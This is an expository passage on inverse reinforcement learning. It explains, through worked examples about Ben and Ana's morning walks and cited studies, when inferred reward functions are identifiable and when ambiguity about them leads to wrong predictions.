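Suppose Ben advances from home 80% of the time and from the market 90% of the time, and otherwise stays put. His morning ends at the café, so the café has a value of 0. His true reward is 0 for staying at home and −0.5 for staying in the market, because he dislikes the smell of fish. An analyst who knows both rewards can recover the rewards for advancing from each place. Another analyst has the correct reward for staying at home but assumes that the reward for staying in the market is also 0.

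| Step | Logarithm of the policy | Correct anchors | Market anchor wrongly set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, advance | −0.22 | −0.35 | −4.85 |
| Home, stay | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Market, advance | −0.11 | 17.92 | 22.92 |
| Market, stay | −2.30 | −0.5 | 0 |

All three sets of rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. With the correct anchors, stepping into the café is worth about 18. The reward has to be this large to make Ben hurry nine times out of ten, because he loses only 0.5 and a tenth of the future reward by waiting.

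The wrong anchor makes the reward for advancing 5 too high in the market and 4.5 too low at home. The initial error of 0.5 grows because staying keeps Ben in the market, so the analyst repeats the mistake for every further step he could stay. These errors, 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + …, add up to 5, which makes the market seem worth 5 more than it is. To explain why Ben leaves the market despite this, the analyst has to raise the reward for going on to the café by 5. To explain why he doesn't hurry to the market from home, the analyst has to lower the reward for setting out by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The analyst would conclude that Ben hates leaving home, when he barely minds it. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same mistake would make the market seem worth 50 more than it is.

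An anchor that ends the episode is safer because an error in its reward counts only once. If the analyst had used stepping into the café as the market's anchor and got its reward wrong by 0.5, the market's value would be off by only 0.5 and the reward for leaving home by 0.45.

Quitting is often an anchor of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid episodes and can stop at any time. The study sets the reward for stopping, and all rewards after it, to 0. From the inferred rewards, the researchers calculated that a publisher would keep more readers and earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and giving away the weaker ones. If quitting is worth some other amount that is the same after every episode, every inferred reward for reading on is off by the same constant. The error is worse if the value of quitting varies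 between episodes, for example because a reader finds it painful to stop at a cliffhanger.

The analyst can't tell from behaviour whether an anchor is wrong, so they need outside knowledge of what an action is worth, such as a price. Anchors are much less plausible when 0 is chosen only for convenience.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach is to assume that Ben's reward depends on where he is and not on what he does there, and that he stays in the café once he arrives. His current place then gives the same reward whether he advances or stays, so his log-odds depend only on where the two actions lead. At home they are ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, so the market must be worth 1.39/0.9 ≈ 1.54 more than home. By the same reasoning, the café is worth 2.44 more than the market. If we set the reward for home to 0, the formula for the reward gives −0.54 for the market and 1.31 for the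 café. Ben therefore likes the café more than home and the market less. Under these assumptions, only a constant added to all three rewards is left undetermined.

Fu and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2018 for environments in which each action has only one possible outcome. Cao and colleagues found that its conditions did not state precisely what the actions had to be like, and on some readings were too weak. If only one action is available, watching someone take it reveals nothing. In their corrected version, two states are linked if a person can reach either of them in one step from the same state, which may be one of the two. Home and the market are linked because Ben can reach either from home, and the market and the café are linked because he can reach either from the market. When each action has only one possible outcome, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly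 when a chain of links joins all the states. The result also holds for uncertain outcomes if each state has as many truly different actions as possible next states, meaning that no action's outcome probabilities can be made by mixing those of the others.

The chain of links breaks if Ana has to spend every day in town and every night indoors, whatever else she chooses. Adding 0.9 to the reward for every night and subtracting 1 from the reward for every day would not change what she does, because each night's gain cancels the next day's discounted loss. She can choose how to spend her days and nights, but she can't have more nights than days, so her behaviour can't show how much she enjoys one compared with the other.

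Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with observed behaviour. Once Ben is in the café, both of his actions leave him there, so under this assumption he should take each one half the time. If he strongly prefers one, no reward function that depends only on his location can explain it. The assumption is reasonable for someone who cares where they end up and finds every way of getting there equally easy. Rawat and Rust say that it rarely holds in economics, where actions usually cost something. A car buyer, for example, cares about the price as well as about having the car.

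### Fixed rewards with a deadline

Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that a deadline can also help, as long as the rewards stay the same while the time runs out. Suppose the café closes after three steps, and nothing that happens afterwards matters to Ben. On the last step, his log-odds of advancing from home include only the gap between the rewards for advancing and staying. One step earlier, they also include how much better it is to start the last step in the market than at home. If he advances from home half the time on the last step and 80% of the time on the step before, his log-odds differ by 1.39. That difference comes entirely from the future, so starting the last step in the market is worth 1.39/0.9 ≈ 1.54 more to him than starting it at home, a value that a single unchanging policy would not determine.

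Kim and colleagues assumed that each action has only one possible outcome and that there is nothing to gain after the deadline. Cao and colleagues extended the result to chance outcomes and to any known reward at the end. They require that a person who begins in the starting state could be in any state at the last decision. They also require enough variety among the person's possible sequences of actions. Each sequence gives a list of the expected discounted time spent in each state. The rewards are identifiable up to a constant if there are as many linearly independent lists as states, but not if there are fewer.

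In an environment without chance, both conditions are met if the person can stay put in the starting state and makes at least one more decision than the number of moves needed to reach the furthest state. Ben can stay at home, and the café, his furthest state, is two moves away, so three decisions are enough. Ana's strict alternation of days and nights would defeat this method too, because she can be in only half of the states on any given step.

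The neighbour would need to watch many short mornings, since one long record contains only one deadline. He would also have to know what each place is worth to Ben when time runs out, which means having an anchor for every place. If the deadline is a closing time or the end of a game, it might be reasonable to assume that every place is then worth 0. The assumption that rewards stay fixed is harder to defend when someone gets thirstier as the morning goes on, since an observer could mistake growing thirst for a response to the deadline.

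### A few known features

Most applied work limits the reward function in a simpler way, by assuming that it is a weighted sum of a few things the analyst can measure, called *features*:

$$r(s,a) = \theta_1 r_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_K r_K(s,a)$$

The analyst knows the features $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and only has to infer the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$. For a driver, the features might be travel time, distance and hills. Rawat and Rust require fewer weights than there are free numbers in the policy. In the example with four places, the policy has 8 free numbers, so there would have to be fewer than 8 weights.

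Having few weights is not enough to make them identifiable. The theorem of Cao and colleagues implies that the weights are identifiable exactly when the only combination of the features that amounts to potential shaping is the one that gives every feature a weight of 0. Height gained, with descents counted as negative, breaks this condition when there is no discounting. Every route between the same two places has the same total, so a walker's choice of route can't show whether she likes to finish higher than she started. Counting only the climbs would avoid the problem, because some routes between the same two places involve more climbing than others.

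The assumption is plausible when the analyst has good reason to think the list of features is complete. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues thought any list would miss something the person cared about. If drivers avoid speed cameras and cameras are not on the list, the weight may end up on whatever roads with cameras have in common, such as being straight. If the list is short enough, a poor fit may show that it is a bad one, but a bad list can also fit well when the missing feature nearly always occurs with a listed one.

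Coffee and company are the extreme case because both features are 1 at the café and 0 at the library, so their difference is 0 everywhere. Even if the neighbour assumes that Ana cares about nothing else, he can't separate the two weights until Ben spends a morning somewhere else.

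## Does watching the person in other situations settle the question?

Ben starts spending his mornings at the library, where he has an essay to finish. Ana now goes to the café on 73% of mornings instead of 88%. From her old mornings, the neighbour knows that $\text{coffee} + \text{company} \approx 2$. Now each place offers one of the two, so her new mornings give

$$\text{coffee} - \text{company} = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

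Coffee is therefore worth 1.5 to Ana, and Ben's company is worth 0.5. Other explanations that fitted the old mornings do not fit the new ones. For example, if coffee were worth 3 and Ben's company were worth −1, Ana would now go to the café 98% of the time. After 100 mornings of each kind, the neighbour's margin of error on each weight is a little under 0.4.

This solution assumes that Ana's goal and her noise have stayed the same, and that nothing else about the two places matters to her. Suppose Ben moved to the library because he and Ana had quarrelled. The two equations would then describe her feelings about him at different times, and combining them would give the wrong answer for both times. Or suppose poor sleep has made her choices twice as noisy. Log-odds of 1 would then mean a difference in value of 2, so coffee would be worth 2 and Ben's company 0.

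Leaving out a feature can do less harm. If Ana also likes the café's big windows, the 1.5 is the value of the coffee and the windows together, but Ben's company is still worth 0.5. The neighbour can test some of these assumptions on mornings when Ben stays at home. If they hold, Ana should choose the café 82% of the time on those mornings. This test would not reveal the effect of the windows, because they are there whenever the coffee is.

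### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh ask how much an observer could learn this way if he could arrange any situation. They assume that the person always makes the best choice and that rewards depend only on the state. They call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if the same policies are best under both in every possible environment with the same states. They prove that two functions are equivalent only when one can be turned into the other by multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding the same constant.

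Every reward function that isn't constant therefore has a standard form, in which the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the earlier example, Ben's walk could reflect a liking for the café, with rewards of (0, 0, 1) for home, market and café, or a dislike of home, with rewards of (−2, −1, 0). The standard forms are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1), which differ, so his behaviour in some environment would distinguish them. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity in units and zero point *representational* unidentifiability, and no experiment can remove it. They call the ambiguity that remains once the rewards are in standard form *experimental* unidentifiability.

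They also give a procedure for removing it. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. In each match, the person can stay in one state for good or move to another, and the choice shows which is better. A single environment can hold matches between many separate pairs of states, so each round halves the number of candidates.

Suppose the tournament shows that Ben likes the café best and home least. The experimenter then lets him choose between staying in the market permanently and a lottery that permanently sends him to the café or home. If he accepts a 50% chance of the café, the market is worth at most 0.5 on the standard scale, and the next lottery offers a 25% chance. If he refuses, the next one offers 75%. Each answer halves the range of possible values, and one environment can include a lottery for every remaining state.

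The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for rounds of lotteries.

The lotteries measure Ben's rewards correctly only if he judges them by their average reward. If he dislikes gambling for its own sake, he will turn down lotteries that are better on average, and the market will seem more valuable than it is. The experimenter must also see his whole policy in each environment and be able to send him anywhere, which Amin and Singh themselves call unrealistic.

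### Two environments can be enough

If people choose noisily, fewer environments are needed. Cao and colleagues prove that two can identify the reward function up to an additive constant, provided they differ in the right way. The noise also provides a unit for measuring rewards, so their scale is not left unknown as it is in Amin and Singh's result.

Suppose Ben can be at home or at the café, and in each place he can stay or set out for the other. Time goes on without end, and the discount factor is 0.9. Two explanations of his behaviour are:

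| Action | He likes being at the café | He likes setting out for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Set out for the café | 0 | 1.8 |
| Stay at the café | 1 | 0.8 |
| Set out for home | 0 | −2 |

The two columns differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 2 at the café. If every walk succeeds, both give the same policy, and Ben sets out from home 67% of the time. When floods turn him back on nine walks out of ten, the policies differ. He sets out 58% of the time if he likes being at the café, since he rarely gets there, and 78% of the time if he likes setting out, since he still gets his 1.8 for each attempt.

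The flood makes it possible to tell the explanations apart because the amount that potential shaping adds to an action's reward depends on where the action leads. A potential of 2 at the café adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to a walk that always gets there, but only 0.18 to a walk that gets there one time in ten. A single reward function can't include both amounts.

The general argument uses the formula that recovers rewards from a policy and a set of state values. If the rewards are the same in both environments, then

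$$\ln \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') = \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

for every action in every state. The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two environments. An observer who knows both environments and both policies has only the state values $v_1$ and $v_2$ left to find. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if these equations determine the state values up to a constant.

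Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition a computer can check. It uses the *rank* of the equations, which is the number left after removing any whose left-hand sides are combinations of the others. With $|S|$ states and two environments, there are $2|S|$ unknown state values. One must remain undetermined, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the behaviour. So the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2|S| - 1$. With three environments, the rank must be $3|S| - 1$.

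Ben's two places and two actions give four equations with four unknowns, so the rank has to be 3. To check this, suppose we could add $w_1$ to the state values without the flood and $w_2$ to the state values with it, and still satisfy every equation. Staying has the same result in both environments, so the equations for staying give $0.1\,w_1 = 0.1\,w_2$ in each place. The two changes must therefore be the same, and we can call them both $w$. Setting out from home gives

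$$w(\text{home}) - 0.9\,w(\text{café}) = w(\text{home}) - 0.9\,\big[0.1\,w(\text{café}) + 0.9\,w(\text{home})\big]$$

which is true only if $w(\text{café}) = w(\text{home})$. The equation for setting out from the café gives the same result and adds nothing new. Only a constant is left undetermined, so the rank is 3. If the road were clear in both environments, any $w$ would satisfy the equations and the rank would be only 2.

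Even when the two environments pass this test, the goal can be hard to identify. If the flood turned Ben back on only half of his walks, he would set out 65% of the time under one explanation and 69% under the other. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take about 500 of his decisions at home, compared with about 20 when it turns him back on nine walks in ten. Cao and colleagues warn that estimates can be unstable if the two environments barely satisfy the condition. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank look higher than it is, so Rolland and colleagues calculate how large a safety margin the test needs.

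Randomly generated environments usually differ enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues ran 100 trials with random environments of 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. They also simulated walkers on a grid of 100 squares. The walkers' steps went astray 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other, and the two resulting policies were enough to recover the reward function up to a constant.

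### Two discount factors

Comparing two people who share a reward function and an environment, but differ in patience, can also reveal the reward function. The less patient person's choices depend more on immediate rewards, so the comparison helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Rolland and colleagues show that this works exactly when one policy would be enough to identify a reward function that depends only on the state. If every action has a single possible outcome, this condition means that a chain of links must join all the states, as in the previous section. The reward function that the two people share can still depend on the action.

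An experimenter can't easily make Ana less patient, but could get the same effect by ending the session at random. If nothing after the end matters to her, a 10% chance of stopping after each step lowers her effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81. Comparing two people is riskier. Rolland and colleagues assume that their "experts" share one reward function, but Ana and Ben may not like coffee equally, and people who differ in patience may also differ in other ways.

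### Things the person cannot influence

Suppose Ana gets 5 extra points of reward for everything she does on sunny days. She can't change the weather, so whatever she does, she gets the same extra reward today and on every later sunny day. This adds the same amount to the value of every action, so her policy doesn't change.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward function, even up to a constant, if part of the state changes independently of the person's actions and of the rest of the state. They call this part an *exogenous variable*. The result applies even if the variable behaves differently in each environment, so moving her to a town with a different climate wouldn't help.

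The neighbour can still find out whether sunshine makes Ana prefer the café to the library, because that affects what she does. To find out how much she enjoys sunshine itself, he would need to watch her when she could choose her weather, for example by taking a train to the coast.

Economic models often include exogenous variables, which the agent cannot influence. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while one such variable, its productivity, changes by chance. With 400 states and two environments, identifying the reward function required a matrix of rank 799, but the actual rank was 552. They could identify the reward function only after restricting it to a weighted sum of three known features. They also simulated walkers on a windy grid. Observing up to four wind patterns narrowed the possible reward functions, but further patterns added nothing.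 The reward function was still not identifiable, although the remaining ambiguity did not affect predictions for other winds.

### Choosing what to watch

Most observers can't build whatever environment they want, but they may be able to choose one from a list. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to one square of a maze. It may also like another square that it passes on the way. Moving the mouse to a maze where the first square is far away and the second is close could show how much it likes each.

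Amin and Singh propose choosing one environment at a time. For each candidate, the experimenter calculates the volume of remaining reward functions it would rule out in the worst case, and picks the one with the largest volume. (They use volume because there are infinitely many reward functions to count.) This *greedy* method cannot be far from the best possible one, because no experiment rules out more reward functions late in the sequence than it would have earlier. If the best strategy could guarantee ruling out a certain volume with 10 environments, the greedy method would come within 1% of the total volume after about 46.

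They tested a version of this method on simulated mazes with 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With only one maze, even the best method got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5. After 25 greedily chosen mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random selection methods. The greedy method had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

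For people who choose noisily, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the policy in each environment would change if the rewards changed slightly. If the policy wouldn't change at all, that environment provides no information about that change in the rewards. The observer first watches the person in every available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. After that, the observer chooses whichever environment should add the most to what they already know.

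They prove that once the rough estimate is good enough, the loss from using the inferred rewards falls roughly in proportion to the number of observed paths. The bound depends on how many aspects of the reward function the environments can reveal, not on how many environments are listed. Adding near-duplicates to the list therefore only lengthens the first stage. In an environment outside the list, loss may also come from aspects of the reward function that no listed environment reveals. More observation in the listed environments cannot reduce that additional loss.

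In simulations with 100 mazes, a version of the method that skipped the first stage did as well with 20 paths as an observer who cycled through the mazes did with 100. The full method took about 60 paths to catch up with the shorter version, so the first stage, which the proof requires, seems longer than necessary in practice. Choosing environments carefully made no difference when they all gave the same information about the rewards.

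Villin and colleagues also found that their method often chose mazes with no reachable goal. In the open ones among these mazes, the simulated walker wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach. The neighbour could likewise watch Ana on a morning when the café and library are both shut. If she still walks towards the café, she may like the street it is on.

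The simulated choosers in these experiments followed the assumed behavioural model exactly. But changing a person's environment may also change how they choose. Someone in an unfamiliar maze might explore it out of curiosity, and an observer who ignored this would mistake the curiosity for a preference for certain squares.

### When other people are part of the environment

In a game, a player's best action depends on what the other players do, so a change in their behaviour can distinguish between explanations, as Ben's move to the library did. Suppose a ranger patrols the north of a park on half of all days and the south on the other half. A poacher goes north 73% of the time, which means going north is worth 1 more to him than going south. Perhaps the north has more animals, and he either doesn't care whether the ranger catches him or values being caught at −4. Both explanations fit because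 the risk of capture is the same in both places, so it doesn't affect which one he prefers.

If the ranger starts patrolling the north on 80% of days, the poacher who doesn't fear capture will still go north 73% of the time. For the other poacher, the average loss from capture is now 3.2 in the north and 0.8 in the south. The difference of 2.4 outweighs the extra game, so he will go north only 20% of the time.

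*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies this problem in games where a *leader* commits to a policy and a *follower* responds according to the noisy-choice model. The follower's choices depend only on his average reward for each of his actions, given how often the leader takes each of hers. A leader who never changes her policy can learn only these averages.

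The leader doesn't need to learn the follower's exact reward function, only enough to choose a good policy for herself. But Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, if she sticks to one policy while she learns, no amount of data can guarantee her a better-than-even chance of keeping her loss below a certain level.

They therefore propose a method that varies the leader's policy to learn more about the follower. The guaranteed loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as many. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate for the hardest games, except by logarithmic factors.

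The method assumes that the follower responds to each policy without trying to influence later ones. A poacher who realised that the ranger was testing him might stay out of the north for a few weeks so that she would stop patrolling it. His choices would then reflect what he wanted her to believe as well as where he wanted to hunt.

### Situations nobody has faced

Some experiments are possible in theory but can't be run in practice. An economist who wants to know how Danish car buyers would respond to a lower tax can't set the tax, and the neighbour can't send Ben abroad to see what Ana does. Rolland and colleagues suggest that observers could instead watch one person adapt as their environment naturally changes over time. But other things usually change at the same time. A tax cut may coincide with a recession, and Ben's move may coincide with a quarrel.

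Some situations have never happened to anyone. For example, nobody has had to decide whether to live for a thousand years, so no one's past choices directly show whether they would want to. An observer can assume that the same few features that matter in familiar situations would matter in this one, but has no observed behaviour to test that assumption against.

This problem remains even for people who are perfectly rational. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 25% chance that animal suffering counts as much as human suffering and a 75% chance that it doesn't count at all, and she acts on the average. Her sister Clara is certain that it counts a quarter as much. The sisters buy the same food and give to the same charities, and they would act alike in any other situation that didn't bear on Ana's uncertainty.

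A conclusive argument that animal suffering counts in full would change what Ana does but not what Clara does. Someone who knew the argument and wanted to help both sisters would have to treat them differently, even though they had always behaved the same way.

One objection is that Ana has a reason to look for such arguments and Clara doesn't, so their behaviour would differ. Ana might read moral philosophy, for example. A helper who already knew the argument could also tell both sisters and see what they did. These objections work when someone knows such an argument or might find one by looking. But if nobody knows the answer and neither sister can make progress on it, Ana has no more reason to search than Clara.

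An observer who understood how Ana thinks might still be able to predict her response to an argument she has never heard. He would need to know how she forms and revises her views about what matters, as well as which actions she currently prefers. A reward function fitted to her choices so far would contain only the average of a quarter, the same number as for Clara.

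## When does the remaining ambiguity lead to wrong predictions?

The neighbour doesn't need to resolve all of the ambiguity. If the noisy-choice model is true and he only asks about the streets he has watched, every reward function that fits gives the same answers. For example, when Ben sets out from home 80% of the time and leaves the market 90% of the time, three sets of rewards fit his behaviour: the logarithm of his policy, one with correct anchors and one with a wrong anchor for the market. The reward for setting out is −0.22, −0.35 and −4.85 respectively. But under all three, walking straight to the café is worth 15.8 more to Ben than staying at home for good, and staying at home for good is worth 4.85 more than going to the market and staying there.

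A reward function's *policy ordering* is its ranking of policies by their average discounted reward. Skalse and Abate showed that all the reward functions that fit a noisy chooser's behaviour have the same policy ordering in the environment where the chooser was observed. If the amount of noise is known, they also agree on the differences in average discounted reward between policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves this and uses it to compare policies using only the logarithm of the observed policy, without finding the true rewards.

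### A crowd in the market

Predictions go wrong when the environment changes. In the simpler version of Ben's example, he gets 1 for stepping into the café and 0 for every other step. A potential of 5 at the market changed these rewards to 4.5 for advancing from home, −4 for advancing from the market and −0.5 for staying in the market, and left the reward for staying at home at 0. If the neighbour infers these changed rewards and a friend uses them to plan Ben's mornings, the friend will correctly send him to the café as long as the streets stay the same.

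Then the market gets so crowded that anyone who stands still ends up back at home. The inferred reward for staying there is still −0.5, but now Ben can follow it with another 4.5 for setting out again. One round trip is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.05. Each further trip starts two steps later and so counts for 0.81 as much as the one before:

$$4.05 + 0.81 \times 4.05 + 0.81^2 \times 4.05 + \dots = \frac{4.05}{0.19} \approx 21.3$$

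Going to the café is worth only 0.9, as before, so the friend would have Ben walk back and forth forever. Under Ben's true rewards, walking back and forth is worth nothing, and he should still go to the café.

The error arises because the neighbour recorded only one reward for each action in each state. The −0.5 was right for a wait that ended in the market. For a wait that ends at home, the same potential gives 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which makes the round trip worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, as it should be. Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping preserves the policy ordering under any transition probabilities if the reward is calculated separately for each outcome and the discount factor stays the same. But the neighbour has never seen a wait end at home, so he cannot know that the −0.5 should become −5.

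### Measuring the distance between reward functions

To find out how bad such errors can get, we need a measure of how much two reward functions disagree. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Subtraction also misses real disagreements. If one function gives 0.001 for coffee and the other gives −0.001, the difference is tiny even though the goals are opposite.

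Skalse and Abate define a family of distances called STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison". The calculation has three steps. It begins by replacing each reward function $R$ with a standard version $c(R)$, which is the same for all reward functions that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any policy, calculate the value $V$ of each state under it, and use the average of $R(s,a,s') - V(s) + \gamma V(s')$ over the action's outcomes. The next step divides $c(R)$ by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which removes differences of scale. The last step takes half the ordinary distance between the two results:

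$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

Their main results use the shortest possible standard version, and the distance then runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose Ben's true rewards for coffee, tea and juice are 2, 1 and 0. With only one state, potential shaping adds a constant, so subtracting the average gives the shortest standard version, which is 1, 0 and −1. If the neighbour infers 2, 0 and 1 instead, the distance is 0.5. A friend who trusted the neighbour would replace Ben's tea with juice, which would lower Ben's reward by half the gap between his best and worst drinks. If the neighbour infers 0, 1 and 2, the distance is 1, and the friend might replace Ben's coffee with juice, which would lower his reward by the whole gap.

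This loss is called *regret*. A small STARC distance always means small regret, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, in which the weights are the discounted number of times the policy is expected to produce each step. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the lists of weights for two policies, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the true and inferred rewards after standardising and rescaling. If the friend moves Ben from policy 1 to policy 2, Ben loses

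$$(\eta_1 - \eta_2)\cdot r_1 = (\eta_1 - \eta_2)\cdot r_2 + (\eta_1 - \eta_2)\cdot (r_1 - r_2)$$

The friend makes the move only if policy 2 is at least as good as policy 1 under the inferred rewards, so $(\eta_1 - \eta_2)\cdot r_2$ is at most 0. The other term is at most the length of $\eta_1 - \eta_2$ times the length of $r_1 - r_2$. The weights for any policy add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which limits the length of $\eta_1 - \eta_2$, and the length of $r_1 - r_2$ is twice the STARC distance. So Ben's loss, as a share of the gap between his best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance.

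Skalse and Abate also prove a bound in the other direction. If the distance is large, some change of policy doesn't reduce the inferred reward but leaves the person much worse off. The distance is therefore 0 exactly when both reward functions rank policies the same way. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so the choice between them matters little.

### How small a change is enough

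The distance between two reward functions depends on the environment, because the standard version and the policies' values both depend on it. In the environment where the neighbour watched a noisy chooser, any two reward functions that fit the behaviour are at distance 0. Skalse and Abate then ask how far apart the same functions can be in a different environment.

If the probability of any outcome changes, even in a single state, some pairs of fitting reward functions will have a distance as close to 1 as we like in the new environment. At least one function in such a pair must be about 0.5 or more from the true one. The same happens if the discount factor changes, unless the person's actions have no effect on what happens next, as with Ana's daily walks, where patience doesn't affect her choices. Both results hold whatever policy the neighbour observed, and whether the person always chooses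 best or chooses noisily. The fitting reward functions can even have different best policies.

Goals that fit the same behaviour can lead to opposite predictions after a small change in circumstances. Suppose again that Ana's walk to the café succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise ends at a closed road, with rewards of 1 for the café and 0 for the road. The average is 0.9. It is also 0.9 if she gets −99 for the café and 900 for the road, or 101 for the café and −900 for the road. The library is worth 0, so in every case she sets out for the café on 71% of mornings. Now suppose the road closes slightly more often and her chance of success falls to 89%. The average becomes 0.89 under the original rewards, 10.89 if she loves the closed road and −9.11 if she hates it. She would set out for the café on nearly every morning if she loves the closed road, and almost never if she hates it.

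If the road changed even less, the rewards would only need to be larger. STARC ignores scale, so a reward of 900 for a closed road counts the same as a reward of 9.

Changing the discount factor can cause a similar mistake. Suppose the friend thinks Ben should be less patient and plans his uncrowded mornings with a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.9. Under the inferred rewards, going into the café from the market is worth −4 and staying in the market forever is worth −0.5/0.15 ≈ −3.3, so the friend would leave him there. Under Ben's true rewards, going in is better at every discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.89, a potential of 12 would cause this mistake, but a potential of 5 would not.

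### Predictions that every fitting reward function shares

The ambiguity does not affect a prediction if every model that fits the data makes it. The economics paper *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) calls such predictions identified. It gives conditions for identifying the effects of nearly any change to rewards, available actions or transition probabilities. An analyst can check these conditions with only data on transitions, and sometimes without any data.

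The three reward functions from the start of this section show how the answer depends on the change:

| What Ben does | Logarithm of the policy | Correct anchors | Wrong market anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out from home, nothing changed | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Sets out from home, with 1 added to the reward for it | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Sets out from home, with the reward for it halved | 80.2% | 80.3% | 84.2% |
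| Leaves the market, nothing changed | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Leaves the market, when waiting there sends him home | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Adding a known amount to an action's reward doesn't lead to wrong predictions. Two reward functions that fit the behaviour differ by potential shaping, and if we add 1 to the same action in both, they still differ by the same shaping. But halving an action's reward also halves any potential it contains, so the potential no longer cancels and the prediction can be wrong. Here the wrong anchor had made setting out look very unpleasant, so halving its reward looks like a large improvement.

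The last row is another version of the crowded market. The logarithm of the policy gives every state the same value, so an analyst who used it would predict that no change in the streets could affect Ben's behaviour.

Removing an action is also safe, because potential shaping shifts all the actions in a state equally, so the others still compare the same way. If Ben orders coffee 80 times in 100, tea 15 times and juice 5 times, and the café runs out of coffee, he should order tea three times out of four under every reward function that fits his behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* applies this to removing an option from an online platform or a treatment from a doctor's menu. It also shows how to calculate what the person would gain or lose from choosing again among the remaining options. Removing an action can be less safe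 if some states disappear with it, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues give extra conditions for that case.

They test both kinds of prediction on American farmland. In a model that Scott published in 2013, landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, and changing the use of a field costs money. Scott needed to fix some of these switching costs to identify the rest, and set them to zero for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead used the resale prices of farmland as a measure of what each field was worth to its owner, and the prices led them to reject the zeros. (This method needs assumptions of its own about how the land market works.)

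The two versions of the model still predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. An analyst interested only in that response, which matters for farm subsidies and biofuel rules, would get the same answer even with the wrong switching costs. But if replanting became more expensive, as it might under a tax on fertiliser, the two versions would predict changes in opposite directions.

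A percentage subsidy for entry causes the same problem in their simulations of firms entering and leaving a market. If the analyst wrongly assumes that a firm gets nothing for its equipment when it closes, entry looks less attractive than it is. The inferred entry cost must then be low, or even negative, to explain why firms enter. Reducing a negative cost by a percentage moves it closer to zero, which makes entry less attractive, so the analyst can predict that the subsidy discourages entry when it actually encourages it.

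Restricting the form of the reward function can make some otherwise ambiguous predictions reliable, if the restriction is true. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published forecasts about markets becoming more volatile, or moving to a new long-run average, are identified under the restrictions that economists usually impose. The Danish car study that Rawat and Rust describe probably needs similar restrictions. A tax cut lowers the price of a new car by a known amount, but it also changes the resale price the buyer can expect, and so changes the consequences of buying.

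Even when all the fitting reward functions predict the same behaviour, they may differ on whether the person is better off. If Ana moved to a sunnier town with the same café and library, the neighbour could predict her walks correctly, but he could not say how much happier the move had made her, because her walks don't show how much she enjoys sunshine. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying welfare.

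### Moving to a new environment without knowing the goal

An observer who has watched a person in only one environment usually can't safely predict what they will do if their actions start to lead to different states. If he has watched them in several environments, he may be able to predict their behaviour in a new one even if the reward function is still ambiguous. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits the person's behaviour in two environments gives the right policy in a third exactly when watching the person in the third would reveal nothing more about the rewards.

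We can check this condition before observing the person in the third environment. Adding that environment to the equations adds $|S|$ unknown state values, one for each state. If the rank of the equations rises by exactly $|S|$, the new equations only determine the new state values, and every reward function that is still possible gives the right policy there. If it rises by more, at least one of those reward functions gives a wrong policy, and observing the person there would rule it out.

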